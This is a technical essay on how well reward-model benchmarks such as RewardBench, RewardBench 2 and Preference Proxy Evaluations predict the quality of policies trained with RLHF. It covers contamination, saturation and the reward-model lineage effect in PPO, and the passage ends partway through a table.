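Labels can come from people's preferences or from a check of the facts. A factual check gives a firmer standard, since a reward model can in principle get every item right, but it restricts the benchmark to what someone can check. RewardBench 2, for example, has no items that test whether a reward model can recognise a tactful letter of condolence, which is the kind of judgement RLHF is meant to capture. The alternative is to collect votes. *Preference Proxy Evaluations* uses 16,038 votes from LMArena's public chatbot comparisons, along with a separate set of items with verified answers.

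"Verified" labels also vary in reliability. A program can determine whether a response contains the letter u, but the factuality labels rest on two language models' opinions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with every factuality label that survived filtering, yet it scored only 73.3 on factuality when tested as a judge on the finished benchmark. The difference in prompts probably explains this. For labelling, the model had to pick the most accurate response, while as a judge it had to pick the best one or rate each out of ten. A judge's score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

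### Planted errors and natural ones

The easiest way to get a wrong response is to add an error to a correct one, or to tell a model to make a mistake. LMArena objects that pairs made this way don't resemble the responses a reward model has to score during RLHF, where the policy makes mistakes without being told to.

Malik and colleagues built versions of their factuality domain with only natural errors, only induced errors, and a mixture, and reward models scored lowest on the natural errors. A benchmark made entirely of induced errors would therefore overstate how well a reward model can catch a real policy's errors. Using only natural errors would have left too few items, so they chose a mixture in which somewhat more than half the items have induced errors. The Focus domain, where all the wrong responses answer a deliberately altered prompt, is now close to solved, with several reward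 models scoring above 95%.

### Contamination

Once a benchmark's data is public, it can end up in training data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), at the company Skywork, trained two reward models on 80,000 preference pairs, and the larger one took first place on RewardBench. Nathan Lambert, who led the work on RewardBench, later searched those pairs for the benchmark's prompts. The matches he lists in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination* add up to 673 prompts, or 23% of the benchmark, including 233 of the 447 in mathematics. His script counted any shared run of seven words as a match, so some matches may be stock phrases.

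The overlap was apparently an accident. Some of Skywork's data came from Magpie, a method in which a language model receives an empty chat template and makes up the user's request. Llama 3.1 405B had written requests that matched the benchmark's. Lambert guesses that Meta had trained the model on some of the benchmark's prompts and that the model reproduced them. Skywork released a cleaned dataset, and Lambert flagged the affected models on the leaderboard. On RewardBench 2, which used new prompts, the 27-billion-parameter models from before and after the cleaning scored 75.8 and 75.3, so the leaked prompts gave no visible advantage.

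Contamination is harder to find when developers keep their training data private. Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, examined a later Skywork model, trained on 40 million pairs, which had raised the best RM-Bench score from 86% to 96%. Skywork hadn't released the data, so Wang tested the model indirectly with JudgeBench, another public benchmark. Its 154 knowledge questions end with an instruction to repeat the letter of the chosen answer five times. Wang removed the instruction and the repeated letters, leaving the answers intact. The model's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 66.9%, a loss of 21 questions. Four other Skywork models lost between seven and nine questions.

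Wang takes this as a sign that the model had overfitted to the format of those questions, but says it doesn't prove Skywork trained on the benchmark. The same concern applies to RewardBench 2, whose prompts were unseen in June 2025 but have been publicly available since then.

### Saturation

RewardBench scores are now so high that they no longer distinguish between good reward models. By July 2025 the best score had risen from 95.1% to 97.8%. At that level, a wrong label in the benchmark can affect a score as much as a fault in the reward model.

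Scores on RewardBench 2 are about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. One of the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained scored 88.9 on the original and 72.6 on the new version, and a weaker one scored 77.0 and 49.8. Some of the drop comes from the four-response format, judging by the arithmetic above, and the rest comes from harder material.

The harder benchmark doesn't necessarily put reward models in a different order. Across 17 of the team's own models, scores on the two versions had a Pearson correlation of 0.97. RewardBench 2 also correlated at 0.89 with LMArena's human votes. But the 17 included three weak models, one with a score of 6, and a few extreme points can produce a high correlation even if the rankings of the good models are unrelated. Skywork's own measurements, which Wang cites, put the correlation between RewardBench 2 and the same human votes at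 0.03. Any of these benchmarks will expose a broken reward model, but when a team is choosing among several strong candidates, the winner may depend on which benchmark it uses.

### The standings

Malik and colleagues list these as the top seven models on RewardBench 2 as of April 2026. None of the models in their list dates from 2026.

| Model | Used as | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties |
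|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | Judge | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b | Judge | 80.5 | 84.6 | 48.8 | 71.6 | 90.7 | 97.0 | 90.6 |
| PGRM | Reward model | 80.0 | 79.4 | 50.6 | 74.0 | 92.9 | 94.2 | 88.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
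| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Reward model | 78.4 | 79.9 | 50.0 | 77.0 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Judge | 77.7 | 67.4 | 57.5 | 85.2 | 90.9 | 84.1 | 80.9 |

The leader has 8 billion parameters and generates no text, yet it outscores judges many times its size. It is related to the model that Wang suspected but was trained on less data, and it lost about as much in the JudgeBench test as the other Skywork models. The two Gemini models are by far the best at mathematics and by far the worst at Focus. The Letter Two's *Ai2's RewardBench 2 Is a Tougher Benchmark* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash was among the leaders when the benchmark appeared.

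If we treat the prompts as a random sample, an average score near 80 has a standard error of about one point, mostly because three of the domains have fewer than 200 prompts each. Small differences in the average, such as the half-point between PGRM and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could therefore easily be due to chance. By August 2026, a Stanford database of benchmark results held scores for 188 models on RewardBench 2 and still listed the benchmark as unsaturated.

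## Do benchmark scores predict how people rate the trained model?

When benchmarks disagree about which of several strong reward models is best, only training policies with those models can show which benchmark is right. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues at UC Berkeley (2024) trained nine policies that differed only in the reward model, let the public vote on their answers, and compared the votes with the reward models' benchmark scores. Scores on their own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), had a correlation of 0.77 with the votes. They presented PPE at ICLR 2025 as the first reward-model benchmark tied to people's ratings of trained policies. However, a correlation from nine reward models is very imprecise, and later results are mixed.

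### Two datasets

PPE has one dataset of human votes and one of answers that a program can check.

The votes come from Chatbot Arena, LMArena's public website. A user writes a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the user picks the better answer or declares a tie. Frick and colleagues sampled 50,000 of these comparisons so that 20 strong chatbots appeared equally often, removed personal information and harmful conversations, and kept 16,038. The prompts cover more than 121 languages, and a little over half are in English. The team favoured chatbots already trained with RLHF because they expected those chatbots' answers to be harder for reward models to judge. Ties are excluded when calculating accuracy on this dataset.

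These accuracies are low by the standards of other benchmarks, partly because people disagree with one another, as they do in the older preference datasets. The best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, agreed with 66.6% of the votes, and the best single language-model judge agreed with 67.7%. Voters also like long answers. A rule that always picks the longer answer scores 59.8%, higher than three of the nine reward models in the training experiment. Newer reward models may do better. *DualEval* (2026) reports that a proprietary reward model picked the winner in 74% of 376 general-purpose Arena comparisons, while a public one managed 60%. PPE uses different comparisons, so its figures aren't directly comparable with these.

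The second dataset has 2,555 prompts from five tests with checkable answers: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (science), MBPP-Plus (Python programming) and IFEval (following exact instructions). Each prompt comes with 32 answers, all from one of four models: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-4o mini. The test's own checker marks each answer as correct or incorrect. The team generally dropped prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct because, for example, the few correct answers to a very hard multiple-choice question may be lucky guesses with nonsensical reasoning.

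This dataset resembles RLHF more closely than most benchmarks do, because all the answers to a prompt come from one model and the errors are the model's own.

### The best-of-K curve

The best-of-K curve also uses the 32 answers per prompt, to show how the accuracy of best-of-N sampling changes as the reward model gets more answers to choose from. For each K from 1 to 32, it plots how often the reward model picks a correct answer from K of the 32, drawn at random.

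At K = 1 there is only one answer to choose from, so the curve starts at the model's ordinary success rate. With a perfect reward model, the curve rises steadily because a larger sample is more likely to include a correct answer. But a larger sample is also more likely to include a wrong answer that an imperfect reward model scores too highly.

Suppose 8 of the 32 answers to a prompt are correct. A flawed reward model ranks one confident but wrong answer first, the 8 correct answers next, and the other 23 wrong answers last. The chance of ending up with a correct answer is then:

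| K | Perfect reward model | Flawed reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 70% | 63% |
| 8 | 93% | 70% |
| 16 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 32 | 100% | 0% |

When each correct answer is paired with each wrong one, the flawed model ranks 184 of the 192 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 96%. Yet it fails every time it chooses from all 32 answers, because it scores one wrong answer above all the correct ones. As K, the number of answers it chooses from, increases, the score it gives its pick keeps rising while the true success rate falls, which is overoptimisation. Pairwise accuracy barely reflects this because it gives the overrated answer no more weight than any other.

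Real reward models show milder versions of the same pattern. On Claude 3 Haiku's answers, InternLM2-7B-Reward averaged a 56.5% success rate across the five tests at its best values of K, but only 46.2% at K = 32. The declines were clearest in programming, where many of the reward models got worse as K grew. Frick and colleagues chose 32 partly because, they say, picking the best of 32 answers moves the output distribution about as far as PPO does.

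They summarise each curve by its highest point, its value at K = 32, and its average squared distance from a perfect picker's results. They also calculate pairwise accuracy, using five pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer per prompt, and the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is roughly the chance that a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one, after rescaling the scores for each prompt.

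### Nine policies and 12,190 votes

To find out which of these measurements matter, the team trained policies and let people judge them.

1. **Choose the reward models.** They picked nine popular, recent, general-purpose models that did well on RewardBench, expecting these to be the hardest to tell apart. Cost kept the number at nine.
2. **Collect prompts.** They took 7,000 from the same pool of 50,000 Arena battles, 500 from MMLU-Pro and 500 from MATH, avoiding the MMLU-Pro and MATH questions in PPE.
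3. **Generate responses.** Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the starting policy, wrote 16 responses to each prompt, 128,000 in all. The team varied the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to get more variety.
4. **Build preference pairs.** Each reward model scored all the responses. Its top-scoring response to a prompt became the chosen one, and a response from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The drawn rank was the same for every reward model.
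5. **Train.** The team trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on each reward model's 8,000 pairs.
6. **Vote.** The nine trained policies and three unmodified Llama models competed against each other on Chatbot Arena from 10 to 16 September 2024. Users saw the models' names only after voting. An estimated 6,120 people cast 12,190 votes, about 2,000 for each model.

All nine policies started from the same weights and chose from the same responses, so the reward model was the only planned difference between them.

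The team used the Bradley-Terry model to convert the votes into Arena Scores. The table lists these scores alongside three of the PPE measurements. "Ranking of chatbots" is the Spearman correlation between the reward model's and the voters' rankings of the 20 chatbots in the vote dataset.

| Reward model | Accuracy on votes | Ranking of chatbots | Accuracy on correctness | Arena Score (95% interval) |
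|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 69% | 1216 (1206–1226) |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 62% | 1209 (1199–1219) |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 60% | 1204 (1194–1212) |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 64% | 1200 (1191–1209) |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 61% | 1189 (1181–1198) |
| *None (untrained Llama-3.1-8B)* | | | | 1178 (1168–1187) |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 61% | 1176 (1166–1185) |
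| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 56% | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 63% | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 61% | 1172 (1163–1180) |

Only 44 points on the Arena scale separate the best trained policy from the worst, which gives the best an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−44/400)), or 56%, against the worst. Four of the nine policies scored below the starting model, but their intervals overlap with that model's, so the training may have made no difference. Another four are clearly better than the starting model, and ArmoRM falls in between. The votes therefore separate the reward models that helped from those that didn't, but they can't establish the order within each group.

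The size of the reward model did not predict how people rated the trained policy. The policy trained with Nemotron, which has 340 billion parameters, came last, while InternLM2-7B-Reward beat the 20-billion-parameter model from the same family by 31 points.

Longer answers don't explain the ranking either. Frick and colleagues statistically adjusted the scores for length and Markdown formatting. The top six trained policies kept their order, and the spread shrank only from 44 points to 39.

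### Which measurements tracked the votes

Accuracy on the human votes predicted the Arena Scores best. The paper's headline correlation is 0.77, while the correlation for overall accuracy, in the first column of the table, is 0.71.

How well a reward model ranked the chatbots barely predicted how people rated the trained model, with a correlation of −0.05 in the table. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B put the 20 chatbots in nearly the same order as the voters did, better than any other reward model in the experiment, yet it had the lowest accuracy on individual votes. Each chatbot appears in about 1,600 of the pairs, so a reward model can make many mistakes on single answers and still get the averages right. Training doesn't average in this way. To build the preference pairs, the reward model had to choose among 16 responses from one policy, and correctly ranking GPT-4o as generally better than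 Command R doesn't help with that. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* therefore suggests using accuracy to pick a reward model for training, and rank correlation to pick a judge for comparing finished chatbots.

The correctness dataset was also predictive, but less so. The accuracies in the table correlate at about 0.6 with the Arena Scores. MATH was the most predictive of the five tests, with a correlation of about 0.75 for accuracy on its pairs alone. This is surprisingly close to the result for human votes, considering that most Arena prompts aren't mathematical. The numbers from the best-of-K curves added little. Frick and colleagues think this may be because DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, and they expect the curves to be more useful for algorithms with a higher risk of overoptimisation.

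#### The weakest category

The team also tested whether a reward model's performance in its worst category predicts the Arena Scores better than its average performance does. They split the vote dataset into six overlapping categories: hard prompts, easy prompts, instruction following, coding, mathematics, and pairs of similar responses. They put the scores in each category on a common scale, then summarised each reward model by its lowest category score, its highest, or a point in between. For nearly every metric, the correlation with the Arena Scores rose as the summary moved toward the lowest score, and for accuracy it peaked at 0.80.

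Their explanation is that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. Nemotron's results fit this explanation, since it tied for third of the nine on instruction following but was eighth on coding prompts, and its policy finished last. OffsetBias is an exception. It was seventh or lower in all six categories, yet its policy finished fourth.

The policies in this experiment also had little opportunity to exploit the reward models' errors, because the starting policy wrote all the responses before training began. Under PPO, a policy that produces a kind of answer the reward model overrates can learn to produce more of it and earn more reward. A weak category would still have harmed training here through badly chosen preference pairs, which may be enough to explain why the weakest category matters. The improvement from 0.77 to 0.80 is far too small to be reliable with nine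 reward models, so the better evidence for the weakest-category rule is that the same trend appeared with almost every metric.

#### Why RewardBench pointed the wrong way

Among these nine, reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce policies with lower Arena Scores. This doesn't make RewardBench misleading in general, because the team had selected the nine partly for their high RewardBench scores, which removed most of the variation needed for prediction. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between scores on RewardBench and on PPE's human votes across a wider range of 17 reward models, including some very weak ones.

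The Skywork models probably contributed to the negative result. The larger one had ranked first on RewardBench after training on data that overlapped with the benchmark's prompts, but the policies trained with each Skywork model finished slightly below the untrained model. Whatever the cause, by September 2024 a team choosing among the top models on RewardBench had no reason to expect a better policy from a higher-ranked one.

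### How much can nine reward models show?

A correlation from a small sample is imprecise, and the Fisher transformation gives a standard estimate of how imprecise. It converts the correlation *r* into a quantity *z* whose error is roughly normal, with a standard error that depends only on the number of data points *n*:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

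For *r* = 0.77, *z* is 1.02. With nine reward models, the standard error is 1/√6, or 0.41, so the 95% interval for *z* is 0.22 to 1.82, which converts to correlations of 0.22 to 0.95. PPE would be nearly useless for choosing between two good reward models if the true correlation were 0.22, but it could replace most of the training runs if the correlation were 0.95. For the correlation of 0.71 in the table, the lower end of the interval is close to zero.

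The interval around 0.77 is wide mainly because it is based on only nine reward models. More votes on the same policies wouldn't have narrowed it much. Each Arena Score has a standard error of about 5 points, while the nine scores have a standard deviation of 17, so most of the variation between policies is real. With 30 reward models, the interval would be 0.57 to 0.88, but that would take 21 more training runs and thousands more votes.

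The interval also assumes that the team chose the metric in advance, but they compared 7 metrics in 7 categories on the vote dataset and 5 metrics on 5 tests for correctness, for a total of 74 correlations, and then highlighted the best. If 74 independent metrics were unrelated to policy quality, there would be about a 43% chance that at least one would reach a correlation of 0.77 with nine data points. The real metrics overlap heavily, so the true chance is lower. Accuracy was also an obvious candidate beforehand, and the paper bases its case on a consistent pattern across categories. Still, the best of many correlations will usually be weaker on new reward models.

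The correlation between overall accuracy and Arena Score depends heavily on two of the nine data points, the Athene models. Without them, it falls from 0.71 to 0.28, with an interval from about −0.6 to 0.85. Removing the two best performers would weaken most correlations because it narrows the range, so the drop doesn't show that the relationship is false, but it does show that PPE's votes provide little evidence about the order of the other seven. Four of PPE's nine authors also worked on Athene. They couldn't have influenced the blind votes, but seeing the same result with other developers' reward models at the top would be reassuring.

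Frick and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. They used a single starting policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through preference training, and this may partly explain why four reward models failed to improve it. They also used DPO instead of PPO. A reward model that labels a fixed set of responses well may do worse when a policy is trained to maximize its scores, so the 0.77 figure may not carry over to training that takes hundreds of GPU-hours.

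The benchmark is also closely related to the test, because PPE's votes, most of the training prompts and the final ratings all come from Chatbot Arena users. This is ideal for a developer who wants to do well on Chatbot Arena, but the experiment provides no evidence about users with other needs, such as those who use a model trained for medical records.

### Later evidence

Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment with live votes. Several later projects have compared benchmark scores with training outcomes in other ways, and their results suggest that whether the scores predict the outcomes depends on the benchmark and on the reward models compared.

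The least favourable result for PPE comes from *R-Align* (2026), which tested generative reward models that write a rationale before giving a verdict. The models' accuracy on PPE's human votes correlated at only 0.22 with the performance of the policies trained with them. The correlations were also low for RewardBench 2 (0.38) and HelpSteer3 (0.37). This counts against accuracy as a general predictor, but the reward models' accuracies on HelpSteer3 all fell between 73% and 76%, and differences that small can't predict much. *R-Align* also proposes a rival metric, so it isn't a neutral test. Even so, a developer choosing from a shortlist of good reward models faces similarly small differences in score.

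*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) has a design closer to that of Frick and colleagues and nearly twice as many reward models. It used 17 of them to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, with GRPO instead of DPO. Scores on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results. Scores on CARE, a benchmark of cultural awareness, explained more than 60%, which corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.77. With 17 reward models, the interval around 0.77 is about 0.47 to 0.91, much narrower than the one for PPE, which the study didn't test. Both comparisons used the same reward models and policies, so the choice of benchmark can determine whether scores predict the policies' results at all.

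*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) also reports a mismatch between reward models' results on human-preference tests and their results in reinforcement learning. It concludes that standard preference datasets may miss abilities that matter in training.

Other developers have treated the link between PPE and training results as settled. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) calls PPE a reliable benchmark for real-world use because of its "strong correlation" with RLHF performance, but doesn't mention that the correlation comes from a test of nine reward models using DPO. *J1* (2025), which trains language models to act as judges, uses PPE as one of its main tests.

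PPE's age is another problem. Its developers recognised that the data could leak into training sets and said they could replace the votes at any time with new ones from Chatbot Arena. But *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) still describes the vote dataset as 16,038 pairs, the same number as in 2024. The answers in the original set come from chatbots such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Today's reward models have to score output from much stronger policies, whose mistakes may be harder to spot.

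## Do benchmark scores predict the outcome of PPO training?

A reward model with a low benchmark score will probably train a poor policy in PPO. Among decent reward models, however, the score does little to predict which one will train the best policy. The main evidence comes from RewardBench 2 (Malik et al., ICLR 2026), which tested the same reward models in best-of-N sampling and in PPO, with the same starting policy. A higher benchmark score usually meant better answers in best-of-N sampling, but the three highest-scoring reward models produced three of the five worst policies in PPO.

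### Best-of-N sampling with 113 reward models

The best-of-N experiment used prompts from seven tests: GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), HumanEval+ (programming), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning), PopQA (factual questions), IFEval (following exact instructions) and AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended chat). Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI made from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B by supervised fine-tuning, wrote 16 responses to each prompt. Each of 113 reward models then picked one response per prompt, and the team graded the picks.

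Across 113 reward models, average scores on RewardBench 2 and on the seven tests had a correlation of 0.87. If the models were independent, the 95% interval would be 0.82 to 0.91, far narrower than the interval for PPE's nine models.

Scores in the Factuality domain correlated most closely with the results. Math scores predicted results well on both the mathematics and programming tests. Focus and Ties scores were less predictive, probably because none of the seven tests directly measures either skill. IFEval and PopQA results were harder to predict than the rest, but those two tests also correlate less with the others.

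Malik and colleagues used a fairly weak model to write the responses because the stronger ones they tried, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, got too many answers right. If 15 of the 16 responses to a question are correct, a reward model that picks at random succeeds 94% of the time, so a perfect one can do only 6 percentage points better, compared with 50 points if 8 are correct. With the stronger models, results on the seven tests stopped correlating with one another, a sign that the differences between reward models were largely noise.

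The 0.87 figure therefore applies to a policy that often fails, and the relationship is probably weaker for a policy that already solves most of the prompts.

### PPO with 17 reward models

For the PPO experiment, the team trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with each of 17 reward models it had built, using 768 GPU-hours per run. The prompts came from the Tulu 3 preference mix, about 270,000 preference pairs labeled by GPT-4o. The team scored each policy on nine tests. The starting policy averaged 54.1, and a version that the Allen Institute had trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3.

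A reward model is easiest to use in PPO if it has the same tokenizer as the policy, so that both split text into tokens the same way. The team used only such reward models, so all 17 descend from Llama 3.1 8B. Fourteen, the same-lineage reward models, started from a Tulu model, either the starting policy itself or a version further along the same training line. The other three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own post-trained version of the same pretrained base.

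The reward models fall into four groups. The best-of-N and PPO columns average different sets of tests, so they can't be compared with each other.

| Group | Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, trained on the Tulu mix or on Tulu and Skywork data | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu-based, deliberately weakened | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
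| Llama-Instruct-based | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu-based, trained on Skywork data only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The nine reward models in the top row differ by almost 19 points on the benchmark, but their policies all finished within 1.2 points of each other, at about the level DPO reached. Even the reward model that scored 49.8 produced a policy that scored 60.2. Once a same-lineage reward model is good enough, something else seems to limit the policy, perhaps the prompts, the training method or the starting model.

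The weakened reward models show how high a reward model might need to score for PPO training to improve the policy. The one that scored 41.4 still raised the policy's score from 54.1 to 56.4. The one that scored 22.1 left it almost unchanged at 54.2, and the one that scored 6.1 lowered it to 38.0.

The Llama-based reward models had the three highest benchmark scores and the three best results in best-of-N sampling, yet the policy trained with the highest-scoring one finished at 54.5, barely above its starting point. A reward model with a benchmark score of 41.4 did as well in PPO training as the best of the three and better than the other two. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint they found for each reward model, so stopping training at a bad moment doesn't explain the low results.

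### Holding the training recipe fixed

These groups differ in more than one way, but the paper's list of training settings allows some closer comparisons. All the reward models below were trained for one epoch at the same learning rate, so they differ only in their starting model and preference data.

| Starting model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
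| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 and 58.9 | 53.6 and 53.0 | 59.5 and 60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.6 and 72.1 | 56.4 and 55.7 | 54.5 and 55.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

With the Tulu data, starting the reward model from Llama Instruct instead of Tulu raised its benchmark score by about 10 points but lowered the policy's result by 3 to 4. With both datasets, the benchmark score rose by more than 4 points and the policy's result fell by 5 or 6. Chance is unlikely to explain drops of 3 to 6 points, because in two pairs of reward models with identical listed settings, the resulting policies differed by only 0.8 and 1.3 points.

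The best-of-N column narrows down the cause. The Llama-based reward models were the best at picking good answers from the responses of Tulu 3 8B SFT, the same policy they later failed to train, so they could evidently rank that policy's responses well before training. The trouble must have arisen during training, when each update changes the responses that the reward model has to score, or in the size and spread of the scores, which best-of-N sampling ignores because it uses only their order.

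#### A mismatch in the prompts

The reward models trained only on Skywork data also lagged, though by less. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the prompts in Skywork's preference pairs, which differ from those in the PPO runs, so these reward models had to score answers to unfamiliar kinds of request. Adding the Tulu data raised the policy's result from 58.5 to 60.4.

Another explanation is that the benchmark overrated the two Skywork reward models. They also did worse than eight of the nine strong same-lineage models in best-of-N sampling, whose prompts didn't come from the Tulu mix. The better of the two averaged 66.7 on the benchmark, with 93.7 on Focus but only 62.9 on Factuality. The best reward model trained from the same starting point on only Tulu data averaged 63.5, with 71.3 on Focus and 74.3 on Factuality. Factuality was the best predictor of the best-of-N results and Focus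 was one of the worst, which suggests that Focus raised the Skywork models' averages but hardly mattered in the later tests.

### One reward model can change the correlation from 0.21 to 0.72

An appendix to the RewardBench 2 paper lists the benchmark, best-of-N and PPO scores of all 17 reward models. The correlations below are new calculations from that list, and Malik and colleagues do not report them. The benchmark scores in a second list in the paper differ by at most 0.6 points.

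| Reward models included | Number | Benchmark and PPO | Benchmark and best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| All except the worst | 16 | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| All except the three weakened ones | 14 | −0.72 | 0.65 |
| The nine strong same-lineage models | 9 | −0.26 | 0.71 |

All four PPO figures come from the same experiment. Reporting only the first would make the benchmark look like a good predictor of PPO results, while reporting only the third would make it look harmful.

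The drop from 0.72 to 0.21 follows from how the Pearson correlation works. It is calculated by multiplying each reward model's distance from the average benchmark score by its distance from the average PPO score, then adding up the products and scaling the total. The average benchmark score is 56.6 and the average PPO score is 57.1. The worst reward model scored 6.1 on the benchmark and 38.0 after PPO, which is 50.5 and 19.1 points below average, for a product of about 966. The products of all 17 models add up to about 1,118, so this one spoiled model accounts for 86% of the total.

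The Spearman correlation, which ignores everything but the ranks, is −0.04 for all 17 reward models.

The figure of −0.72 has a different cause. The 14 reward models that remain belong to two kinds:

- **Strong same-lineage models (9):** an average of 60.6 on the benchmark and 60.1 after PPO.
- **Llama-based or Skywork-only models (5):** an average of 69.4 on the benchmark and 56.4 after PPO.

The second kind of reward model scored higher on the benchmark but led to worse results after PPO training. The difference between the two groups' averages accounts for more than four-fifths of the negative correlation. The correlation therefore mostly reflects where the reward models came from, and it doesn't show that making a reward model more accurate worsens PPO results.

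The correlation of −0.26 among the nine strong same-lineage models means very little. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from −0.79 to 0.49, and the policies' scores differ so little that there is hardly anything to predict.

The benchmark predicts PPO outcomes much better when the three weakened models are added back to these nine. The correlation across all twelve is 0.88, and it stays at 0.88 without the worst model. So when the lineage and the prompts match, a benchmark score can separate bad reward models from adequate ones, but it can't rank the adequate ones, at least on these tests.

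A developer who picked the reward model with the highest benchmark score would have ended up with a policy that scored 54.5. The best policy scored 60.7, and its reward model ranked 13th of the 17 on the benchmark.

### Other benchmarks give the same wrong answer

The team also tested the 17 reward models on RewardBench, RM-Bench and both parts of PPE. Across these models, every pair of benchmarks correlated at between 0.89 and 0.98. The next table shows each benchmark's correlation with the PPO results, again calculated from the listed scores.

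| Benchmark | All 17 | The 14 that were not weakened |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.72 | −0.72 |
| RewardBench | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| RM-Bench | 0.85 | −0.72 |
| PPE, verified answers | 0.78 | −0.72 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.89 | −0.29 |

All five correlations are strongly positive with the weakened models included and negative without them. Consulting several benchmarks wouldn't have helped, because the Llama-based reward models scored high on all of them. Each benchmark tests a reward model on stored responses, regardless of which policy it will train.

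PPE's human votes predicted the outcome of PPO training least badly. But the 14 reward models all scored between 59.5% and 63.5% on them, and the interval around −0.29 includes zero.

Without the three weakened models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and PPE's human votes falls from 0.89 to 0.46. The correlation between RewardBench 2 and the original RewardBench is still high, at 0.91.

### How firm is the lineage effect?

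Malik and colleagues believe they were the first to identify lineage as a factor in how well benchmarks predict RLHF results. They did not establish what causes the effect, and the weaker KL penalty they tried did not close the gap.

One possible cause is that reward models inherit preferences from the model they start from. They still favoured that model's answers when the team separated them by training data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports a related effect, in which reward models built on Llama and on Gemma systematically favour different values. The difference remained when the researchers trained their own reward models on the same amount of data from the same source. A Llama-based reward model might then push a Tulu policy towards features of Llama's writing that don't improve the policy's answers, but nobody has tested this with PPO. Another possible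 cause is low reward variance, which Razin and colleagues studied.

The experiment also used only Tulu 3 8B SFT as the starting policy, so it does not settle whether lineage is the real issue. Repeating it with a Llama Instruct policy would answer that question and take only a few extra runs. If lineage matters, that policy should improve more with Llama-based reward models than with Tulu-based ones. If the Tulu-based ones produced better results again, the Llama-based reward models would be poor for training, whatever the policy.

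The PPE experiment suggests that matching lineage isn't always necessary. InternLM2-7B-Reward clearly improved a Llama policy despite coming from an unrelated model family, while Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which shares the policy's pretrained base, did not. But the experiment used DPO on stored responses, which is closer to best-of-N sampling than to PPO, and in best-of-N sampling the Llama-based reward models also did well on another model's responses. Lineage may matter mainly when the policy keeps generating new responses as it trains.

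### Earlier evidence from 2024

The ceiling had appeared in an earlier experiment. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model with four reward models from the Tulu 2 line, two with 13 billion parameters and two with 70 billion. At each size, one reward model was trained on the UltraFeedback dataset and the other on a larger mixture. Before this training, the 13-billion-parameter policy averaged 56.8 on eleven tests.

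| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 | GSM8K after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
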